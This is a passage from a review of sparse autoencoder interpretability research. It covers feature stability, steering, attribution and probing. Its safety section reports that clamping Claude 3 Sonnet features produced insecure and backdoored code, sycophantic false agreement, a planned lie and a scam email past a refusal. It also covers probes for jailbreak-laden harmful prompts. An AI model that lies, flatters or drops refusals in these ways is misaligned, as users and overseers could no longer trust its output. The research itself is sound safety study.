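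They also tested SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the control that automated scores had failed. Features still got high detection scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Reproducibility can therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one when an average score can't. Because the architecture and SAE settings were the same for both models, this result is also the best evidence so far that part of a dictionary reflects what the model has learned, though it comes from only one small model.

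### Training SAEs to agree

Changing how SAEs are trained can reduce this instability. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live features that returned across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%, under the same strict definition Paulo and Belrose used.

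The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, reducing the live features from 16,384 to 1,699 in the setting where Jedryszek and Crook give counts. The reproducible share rose from less than 2% (at most about 330 features) to 35% (about 600), so the number of reproducible features roughly doubled while their share rose more than tenfold. They suspect that much of the benefit comes simply from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

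Gerasimov and colleagues kept the usual training but pooled the features of several runs. They removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. But some features drifted towards less repeatable directions during that training, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

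*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a possible reason why the same features don't always come back. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so a direction that the model uses both positively and negatively needs two opposite features. In the older theory of dictionary learning, entries that lie along the same line are a known obstacle to recovering a unique dictionary.

### Stitching a large SAE into a small one

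Changing the size of the dictionary raises a further problem, because a larger SAE has to contain something that the smaller one doesn't. Bricken and colleagues had seen broad features split into narrower ones, and Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether that is all that happens. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and compared neighbouring sizes by a procedure they call stitching:

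1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the most similar direction in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, call the feature *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE. On average this improves the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE lacked the information.
3. If the similarity is above 0.7, call it a *reconstruction* feature. Adding it usually makes matters worse, because the SAE then represents the same thing twice.
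4. Swap each group of reconstruction features for the similar features in the smaller SAE.

Together, these steps turn the smaller SAE into the larger one. The threshold comes from the data and is the similarity below which additions tend to help. It was 0.4 for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so a similarity of 0.5 would indicate new information in GPT-2 but repetition in Gemma.

When Leask and colleagues moved from an SAE with 768 features to one with 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's features were novel. One was active on "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed text containing that phrase especially badly. Small SAEs therefore miss some features, and larger ones do more than divide the same concepts more finely.

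But some features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one, the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser, even though a "blue square" feature adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

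They trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary to see whether real features are combinations of this kind. This *meta-SAE* treats each of 49,152 feature directions as a data point and rebuilds it from a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four at a time. The direction for Albert Einstein was a mixture of entries for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o mini picked a feature's label from five options 73% of the time when given the labels of the feature's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE.

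This is good evidence that many features are not the smallest possible units, but it doesn't show that their parts are, because a meta-SAE is itself an SAE with a dictionary of arbitrary size. Its mixtures explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the list of parts for Einstein may be incomplete. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of basic units, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. They did not test SAEs as large as Anthropic's.

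### San Francisco, London and the safety list

Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet show the same pattern at a much larger scale. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the SAE with 1 million features, two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. The features in the larger SAEs were narrower, but close to the original in direction and meaning. Near them was a group of earthquake features with no equivalent in the smallest SAE, and Leask and colleagues would call these novel. There is no good answer to how many San Francisco features Claude has, because the number depends on the size of the SAE.

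The finding that only about 60% of London's boroughs had a feature in the largest SAE also needs careful interpretation. To look for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short text naming it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude labelled those features, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. A borough would count as missing if its feature ranked below fifth or had a vague label. Claude could also represent a borough without a dedicated feature. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

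Frequency has a more systematic effect on which concepts get features. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared how often each name occurs in text with whether an SAE had a feature for it. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly one token in a million for the smallest SAE, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. Dictionary size and a word count are therefore enough to make a decent guess at which concepts an SAE contains.

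This could mean that Claude itself has clearer directions for common concepts, or that an SAE learns whatever occurs often in its own training text. Templeton and colleagues can't tell which, because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text. The second explanation would weaken the fourth claim, since the choice of features would then depend partly on the text used to train the SAE.

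Robert Aizi did a rough test of whether Anthropic's safety-relevant features recur in a larger SAE. He took the 22 that the paper lists for the 1-million-feature SAE and looked for related ones in its list for the 34-million-feature SAE. He counted 7 that recurred and 15 that did not, and inferred that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the published list was probably not exhaustive, and gave 80% odds that the larger SAE contained counterparts for at least some of the missing features.

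The reply is right about what the list can show, since a feature's absence from it may only mean that nobody looked for that feature. Templeton and colleagues write that their SAEs have too many features to inspect, and that they mainly searched with prompts about particular topics. Aizi's count also compares labels between SAEs that differ 32-fold in size, and feature splitting alone would change many labels over that range. The count is therefore very little evidence about whether features come back when only the random seed changes. Anthropic's paper doesn't allow that comparison either, because it reports only one SAE of each size. Going by design alone, Claude's SAEs should be among the more repeatable ones, but the evidence for that comes from SAEs hundreds of times smaller.

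### Artefacts, or samples from a larger set

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. On a pessimistic reading, the features that don't come back from one run to the next are artefacts of training. A more hopeful reading is that the model has far more real directions than any dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different sample of them.

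The hopeful reading doesn't fit the results if every real direction is equally easy to find. If 42% of the features return in any one other run, 58% don't, and the share missing from all eight other runs should be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Paulo and Belrose found 35%. In the GPT-2 experiment, nearly all features should have returned in between 66% and 84% of runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that they tended to return in either very few runs or nearly all of them. The hopeful reading could still be true if some directions are much easier to find than others, which the effect of frequency in Claude makes plausible.

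The stable features largely disappear when the language model is random, so the pessimistic reading can't fully explain the results either. For the unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues propose an explanation between the two readings. If several concepts lie in a space with few dimensions, different runs may find the same space but choose different directions to describe it, just as two arrows can describe a flat sheet of paper by pointing north and east or northeast and northwest. They built artificial data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 20 returned only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane. In GPT-2, too, the space covered by one run's unstable features closely matched those of other runs.

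That result is weaker than it sounds. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, GPT-2's unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones. Two runs can share a space that large and still learn almost entirely different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

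Even for stable features, stability is limited evidence that they are correct, because an SAE could learn the same wrong features every time. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered known directions much better than an SAE with a penalty on activation, but its features are less repeatable on GPT-2.

Several experiments would help to separate the readings:

- **More runs on one model.** If runs sample from a finite set, each new one should add fewer unseen features until almost none are left. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve with a permanent remainder fits their nine runs better, which favours artefacts, but nine runs are few for finding rare directions.
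- **Stitching between seeds.** Adding an orphan to an SAE that lacks it should improve the reconstruction if the orphan carries missing information, and should make it worse if the other SAE already represents the same thing in different pieces.
- **Different text for the SAE.** Training on text in which rare boroughs are common, with the language model unchanged, would show whose reading decides which concepts get features.
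- **Intervention.** If an orphan is a unit that the model uses, removing it should have a specific effect on the output, and removing a random direction from the same space should not.

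## Testing whether a feature does what its label says

A feature could be active on every mention of a concept and still have no effect on the language model's output. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a feature could respond to something consistently "and then have no function." The fifth claim on the list is that intervening on a feature changes the output in the way its label predicts. A label usually comes from the text that activates the feature, so neither a high score nor a match in a second SAE tests this claim. To test it, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs.

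### Clamping, adding, ablating and attributing

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by *clamping*. At every token, they split the residual stream **x** into the SAE's reconstruction and the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, set the activation of feature *i* to a chosen value *c*, and put the two parts back together. Since nothing else changes, the result is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

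where $f_i$ is the feature's real activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction. Other researchers simply *add* the direction, using a fixed amount in place of $c - f_i$, so that every token gets the same push however active the feature already is.

*Ablation* usually means setting *c* to zero. It has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, so it measures what the feature contributes in the text where it occurs naturally. It is also slow, because each feature needs its own run of the model. *Attribution* estimates the result instead. Let *F* be the output of interest, such as how strongly the model favours one next word over another. The feature's attribution is

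$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla F)$$

The gradient ∇*F* measures how *F* responds to very small changes in **x**, and one backward pass through the model computes it for all features at once. The resulting estimate of the effect of zeroing a feature is exact if *F* changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, and gets less accurate the more *F* curves.

Templeton and colleagues used ablation and attribution on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest ablation effects on the answer "Sacramento" had labels for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as their labels would suggest. These results are good evidence for the labels because every feature was at its natural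 strength. But the researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts they found only features that reflected the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

A feature's activation was a poor guide to how much it mattered. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one other, ablation effects correlated at 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. Anthropic's argument that strong activations influence the model most may still hold when comparing strong and weak activations of a single feature, but it fails when comparing different features.

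### The bridge feature at ten times its maximum

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest activation in their data, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

The public version of Claude that Anthropic released the same week went further, mentioning the bridge in most replies even where it was not relevant, according to the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison reproduced a recipe in which the cook melts chocolate chips with seawater and pours the mixture over the bridge, and noted that the model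 seemed to have gone offline after about 24 hours.

This is real evidence for the label. The researchers had written it from text on which the feature was active, then intervened in conversations where it was not active at all, and the output was about the bridge instead of something unrelated. The public demonstration adds that the effect did not depend on prompts Anthropic had picked. But the feature never reaches ten times its maximum by itself, and the layers after it may respond quite differently to such a value. Suppose, as an invented example, that adding *a* units of a direction changes a word's score by

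$$0.2a^2 - 0.5a$$

At a strength of one unit, the feature lowers the word's score by 0.3, while at ten units it raises the score by 15. Someone who tested only the larger value would conclude that the feature promotes the word, although it lowers the word's score at its normal strength.

Templeton and colleagues used such settings because values within the normal range seldom produced interesting results. They suspect the reason is that they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features would be active together. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever. An extreme setting can therefore show that a direction can produce behaviour that fits the label, but not that the model relies on the feature when it ordinarily writes about the bridge.

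### The code error feature

Feature 1M/1013764, labeled "Code error", passed a more demanding set of tests. Templeton and colleagues noticed that it was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", and then tried to rule out simpler labels. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero and on a function called with an invalid argument, so it wasn't limited to typos in code either.

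The researchers next intervened in both directions:

| Prompt | Feature clamped to | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 3 times its maximum | An invented error message |
| Code with the misspelled variable | −5 times its maximum | The result the code would give without the bug |
| The same, with the start of a new input line added | −5 times its maximum | The function again, with the spelling corrected |

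The first row alone might only mean that the direction makes the words of error messages more likely, as the bridge direction might do for words about the bridge. The second row is weaker evidence against this explanation than it may seem, because a model that can't print an error message may well print the answer instead. It does show that steering strongly against the feature stops Claude from reacting to a real bug. The third row is hard to explain by certain words becoming more likely, since Claude had to locate the mistake to leave it out. Templeton and colleagues warn that this last result depends on the details of the prompt.

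A two-sided test is stronger than a test at one extreme setting. Turning the feature up where there is no bug tests whether it can cause the behaviour, and turning it down where there is a bug tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A direction that merely adds error-like text to anything would be less likely to pass both. But −5 times the maximum is no more natural than +3 times, since the encoder never gives a negative activation. Setting the feature to zero on buggy code would be closer to normal use, though it might have little effect, since the researchers suspect that many other features represent errors too.

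A feature for addition gave a result that is even easier to check. It was active on the names of functions that add two numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function, and inactive on functions that multiply. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum while Claude worked out the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Just making Claude more likely to mention addition would not produce that specific wrong answer. The feature was also among the ten with the largest attributions when Claude ran code containing an addition function, which is some evidence about its role when it isn't clamped.

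### Steering against social bias

These single examples made steering look promising enough for Anthropic to measure it. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested whether turning features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down could reduce social bias. The study used 29 features, all related to social biases, according to a short summary on a course website, *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*.

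Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature as awareness of gender bias and asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, its suggestions included both "he" and "she", as do the unsteered samples in the appendix of Durmus and colleagues (2024). With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude explained that the sentence typically continues with a feminine pronoun. The label fits in that the reply is about gender and professions. But a label that names a topic doesn't specify which way the output will move, and "awareness of bias" could just as easily have led someone to expect a more even-handed answer.

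The larger study found the same problem across topics. Turning up the gender feature made the model's answers more biased about gender, as its label might suggest, but also more biased about age. Anthropic called such results off-target effects. Five months earlier, Templeton and colleagues had not yet seen this kind of mismatch between activations and effects.

According to the same summary, turning up a feature for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming the quality of the text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by other researchers, describes the overall result as fewer instances of bias but worse performance. The two descriptions are compatible, because the loss in performance depends on the feature and on how strongly one steers it. The original study is now two years old and concerns a model that Anthropic has long since replaced,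 but it remains the most systematic test of steering on the features behind the headline claims.

### Features against simpler methods

Even if a feature does what its label predicts, a simpler method might work as well. Templeton and colleagues compared features with *few-shot probe directions* on a small scale. To build each direction, they averaged Claude's activations on one or two examples of a concept, then subtracted the average on one or two examples without it. They then added the result to Claude's activations at a strength they adjusted by hand.

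They tried this in seven cases. In two, gender bias and agreement, the simple direction steered about as well as the feature. In the other five, which included code errors, self-improving AI, secrecy and sycophancy, only the feature worked. The researchers couldn't interpret any of the simple directions from the text that activated them most.

The comparison favoured the features. The researchers chose the seven cases because feature steering had already succeeded in them. The simple directions also came from a handful of examples, while the SAE was trained on a vast amount of text. Templeton and colleagues say that their search over steering strengths was not systematic and that, with more examples, other methods may be as good or better. They think features are mainly valuable for suggesting directions that nobody would have thought to look for.

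Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the fuller comparison in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from the automated labels of existing SAE features, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly stood for it. A language model then graded the steered replies from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept was present, whether the reply followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three,

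$$\frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

and counts as zero if any of them is zero. Golden Gate Claude would have scored badly on many prompts by this rule, since a reply about the bridge that ignores the question fails the second test.

Averaged over two layers of each model, the SAE features scored 0.165. Directions made by subtracting average activations had mostly failed in Anthropic's comparison, but they scored 0.239 once they had a proper training set. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The subtracted averages were also much better than the features at detecting concepts.

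This result is strong evidence against SAEs as a steering tool, but it is less direct evidence about the features, because Wu and colleagues used the labels to decide which feature should produce which concept. A feature with a strong and consistent effect would still score close to zero if its label described something else.

### Labels based on outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that much of the problem lay in the choice of features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, they scored each feature separately on how well it captures a pattern in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Few features scored highly on both. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

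That result makes some features look more useful but their labels less reliable. If the features that detect a concept well are mostly different from those that steer output well, a label written from activating text will usually describe what activates a feature, which matters less for steering than the feature's effect on output. Discarding features with low output scores also leaves no usable feature for any concept that has only low-scoring ones.

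One can also write the label from the output in the first place. dlouapre, in an online guide to steering an open model towards the Eiffel Tower, mentions finding the tokens that a feature makes more likely. A quick approximation multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix *U* that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell} = U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

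The tokens with the highest values in **ℓ** are those the feature would promote if no later layer changed the signal. Later layers do change it, so turning the feature up and recording which tokens become more likely is safer, though slower.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) found that labels based on a feature's outputs predicted the effects of steering better than the usual labels, which are based on activating text. Labels that combined the two sources were best at predicting both steering effects and activations. The standard pipeline therefore leaves out information that takes fairly little compute to collect. This fits the low scores in *AxBench*, which took its concepts from the usual kind of label.

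### Gradients against probes

Why should a feature's activity be such a poor guide to its effect? Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical answer. In ordinary text a model's activations vary only in certain combinations, and no amount of such text reveals what would happen if one feature moved without the others. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two features always have the same activation *X*, and the output depends only on the second:

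$$F(f_1, f_2) = f_2, \qquad f_1 = f_2 = X$$

In the text, the output rises by one whenever the first feature does, yet changing that feature alone doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem affects any statistic computed only from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text, unless one makes further assumptions about the model. Their proof covers statistics rather than labels, but an explainer that sees only activating passages has even less information, so the argument should apply to its labels too.

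To see how much this matters in practice, they tested one SAE for each of four models on tasks such as naming a country's language or subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features whose activity was statistically associated with the probability the model assigned to the right answer, ablated them one at a time, and compared the actual change with two predictions. One was the attribution described above, computed separately for each prompt. The other came from a linear probe trained to predict the answer's probability from the feature's strength on the last token.

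| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

(The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.)

The probe predicts the sign less accurately than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change if the feature is inactive there. This happens for about a third of the selected features on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, so the gap in the table exaggerates how often a probe predicts the wrong direction. When Guo and colleagues instead averaged each feature over all positions in the prompt, most of the zeros went away, but the new probes'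 signs still differed from the attribution's for between 16% and 54% of features, depending on the model.

The main example uses Gemma 2 9B and the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, which means this feature had been suppressing the correct answer. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

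The same two features showed the same pattern in a sentence about Lebanon, where removing the first left the probability of "Arabic" at 0.448 and removing the second raised it to 0.462. The effects are small, and neither ablation changed the model's preferred answer in any of the three sentences shown. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it illustrates the finding but adds no evidence for it.

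A fairer comparison used sets of up to ten features, chosen on some prompts and ablated on others. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by probe in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the statistical method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty is too large to say that attribution is better than that method. A larger effect is probably more useful to someone who wants to change a model's answer, but it doesn't show whether the change matches a label.

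Gradient-based attribution becomes less accurate as the change to a feature grows. When Guo and colleagues shifted the selected features by an amount equal to their maximum activation, the attribution was off by more than half its size for between 4% and 24% of them. At five times the maximum, a common setting in Anthropic's demonstrations, it was off by that much for between 65% and 74%. If the results from these smaller models carry over to larger ones, a feature's effect at such strengths is a poor basis for estimating its effect in an ordinary sentence, and researchers interested in both will have to measure them separately.

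## Safety-relevant features: from labels to use

The last of the six claims is that features with labels such as "deception" or "unsafe code" are useful for making models safe. Even a feature with a correct label and a predictable effect when clamped could stay inactive when Claude misleads a user. Templeton and colleagues write that the interesting question about such features is when they activate, and they left most of that question to later work. Since Claude is proprietary, other researchers have had to study it in other models.

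### Labels, examples and steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

An appendix to "Scaling Monosemanticity" lists about 90 safety-relevant features, with short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote. The list is broad, with the dangers of AI category including a feature for the computer game *Universal Paperclips* and the deception category including one for any text that expresses an opinion. Templeton and colleagues describe steering results for only about a dozen features connected with safety, so the evidence for most of the list is the text that activates each feature.

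| Label | Text that activates the feature | Clamped to | What Claude then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | 5 times its maximum | A short program with a memory bug |
| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors in code | Not stated | A program with a backdoor |
| Sycophantic praise | Extravagant flattery, often of rulers | 5 times its maximum | Lavish praise for a false claim |
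| Secrecy | Covert operations, secret court orders, anonymous donations | 5 times its maximum | A plan to lie to the user |
| Treacherous turns | People and companies that break faith | No example shown | |
| Internal conflict | People facing dilemmas | 2 times its maximum | A word it had claimed to forget |

The unsafe code result is the most specific. Without steering, Claude wrote a correct C program that copies the phrase "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The copy needs 14 bytes, one for each of the phrase's 13 characters and one for the character that marks the end of a text in C. With the feature clamped, Claude reserved only 13 bytes and never released them. The program therefore writes past the end of the reserved memory, a common security hole called a buffer overflow. Making Claude more likely to mention security would not by itself produce this bug.

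Claude's backdoor program looks more like an illustration of backdoors than an attempt to hide one. It opened a port and sent the user's input to it, but it also had helpful comments and a variable called "socket_backdoor", which someone hiding a backdoor would leave out. Templeton and colleagues don't report whether either feature is active when Claude writes insecure code without steering, or whether turning it down makes Claude's code safer. They found the unsafe code feature by fitting a classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, but they give no error rate for it.

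Sycophancy in AI safety usually means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is false. The top examples of the sycophantic praise feature are narrower and include a toast to the Emperor Nero. The researchers tested the feature with a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replied that the saying is old. With the feature clamped, it accepted the claim and called the user an unmatched genius, so the feature can produce false agreement as well as flattery. But a sycophantic reply can also agree with a user's mistake in an ordinary tone, and the researchers did not test whether the feature is active in such replies.

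Most passages that activate the secrecy feature involve no lie, but when the researchers clamped it, Claude planned a lie in its scratchpad, a space for reasoning before it answers. No one would have expected this from the label alone, since one can keep a secret by declining to answer. The result shows that clamping the feature can make Claude lie, but not that the feature is active when Claude lies without this intervention.

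"Treacherous turns" is the label most likely to mislead. In AI safety, a treacherous turn happens when an AI system that behaved well while weak turns against people once it is strong enough. The feature with that label (34M/29589962) isn't specific to AI. Its published examples include a company that changes its plans after an acquisition, websites that add advertising once they dominate a market, a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession, and a woman who might leave as soon as things go her way. The appendix describes the feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits these examples much better.

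When the betrayal feature is active, Claude is representing the idea of betrayal, which it must do to follow the plots of many films. This is not evidence that Claude plans to betray anyone. Templeton and colleagues say that the features in this group induce matching behaviour, but the transcript they show is for a secrecy feature. The examples for a neighbouring feature, "biding time", are also about people, such as soldiers and would-be avengers waiting to act.

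Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features that activate when people ask Claude about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity. The researchers write that this doesn't imply malicious goals, because Claude might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless. They also aren't surprised that any of these features exist, since Claude's training text contains many stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots.

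One of their results came without steering. When a user asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the largest attribution for the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general harm feature, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. This is some evidence that a safety-relevant feature contributes to safe behaviour, though it comes from a single prompt and attribution only estimates the effect. Steering can also work against safety. With the scam email feature set to ten times its maximum, Claude dropped its usual refusal and wrote an email asking a stranger for $1 million.

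### The forgotten word

The paper's closest thing to a safety application is a case study in which Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do that, because the word is still in the text it is processing, but Claude reliably replied that it had. The researchers noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that was active just before the reply. When they clamped it to twice its maximum at that point, Claude revealed the word and said that it cannot forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

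This case has some advantages over the other demonstrations. The researchers started from something Claude does on its own, found a feature that was active while it did so, and needed a fairly mild setting. They also say they would not have thought to look for internal conflict, which supports their view that SAEs are good for finding unexpected directions.

The "internal conflict" label explains less than it seems to, though, because more internal conflict could just as well have made Claude hesitate or refuse. The label "openness and honesty" does predict the result. Templeton and colleagues also don't report testing whether clamping unrelated features would change Claude's reply, or whether the conflict feature is active when Claude makes other false claims. It is also unclear how much a false claim to have forgotten something has in common with deception, since Claude may only have been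 playing along with an impossible request.

*EIS XIII* (2024), a commentary written soon after the paper, accepts the safety experiments as proofs of concept for a useful kind of task. It does not accept that they show a harmful behaviour being *competitively* found and removed, because that would require a comparison with other methods.

### Harmful intent and linear probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison for detection. They reasoned that if SAEs are ever to help with hard problems like recognising deception, they should already be competitive on some practical task. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's safety training.

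The researchers compared probes that could use only one or a few SAE features with a baseline linear probe trained on the model's activations. They expected the SAE probes to do worse on familiar prompts but better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with other jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful. For instance, a training prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contained, and a test prompt might ask the model to repeat such a request in capital letters.

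The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. They also trained the SAEs further on conversations, in case ordinary text had left out features that matter in a chat, but this closed only about half of the gap.

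Part of the explanation is that the SAE loses relevant information. If **w** is the probe's direction, its reading of the activations **x** splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

A probe trained on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ can use every feature in the dictionary but not the reconstruction error in the last term. Leaving out the error changed performance by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained further. If these figures use the same measure as the 0.999, a probe on the original SAE's reconstruction would rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 1 in 20 comparisons, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

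Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs, and accidental patterns may have their own features, in which case using few features wouldn't protect against them. A better SAE could supply missing directions, but it wouldn't help if the concept is too complicated for a handful of features. The result contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize basic SAE research.

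The researchers did find SAEs helpful for inspecting their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other differences before training the final probes. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from the cleaning and might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns.

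### A comparison on 113 datasets

Because a single task might happen to suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with standard methods on 113 classification datasets. They tested whether a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data for each dataset would get better final results if SAE probes were added to the options.

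Giving the imagined practitioner the option of SAE probes did not improve results on average, even with few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. This was true even though the practitioner often chose an SAE probe, on up to 40 datasets in some settings. In a separate comparison with some incorrect training labels, SAE probes again gave no meaningful improvement. In ordinary conditions, they beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

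These results seemed to contradict earlier work at Anthropic, in which Trenton Bricken and others found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. But the ordinary probe was still reading only the last token, so they gave it a way to use the whole prompt as well:

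$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector for token *t*. The learned vector **q** determines each token's weight $a_t$, the weights sum to 1, and **v** is the direction the probe reads. The SAE probes outperformed this stronger baseline only 8.7% of the time.

Stronger baselines also changed the researchers' view of their own work. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their new results "substantially more negative" than those in a post they had published a few months earlier. They present the study as one carefully collected piece of evidence rather than a general verdict on SAEs, and say that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

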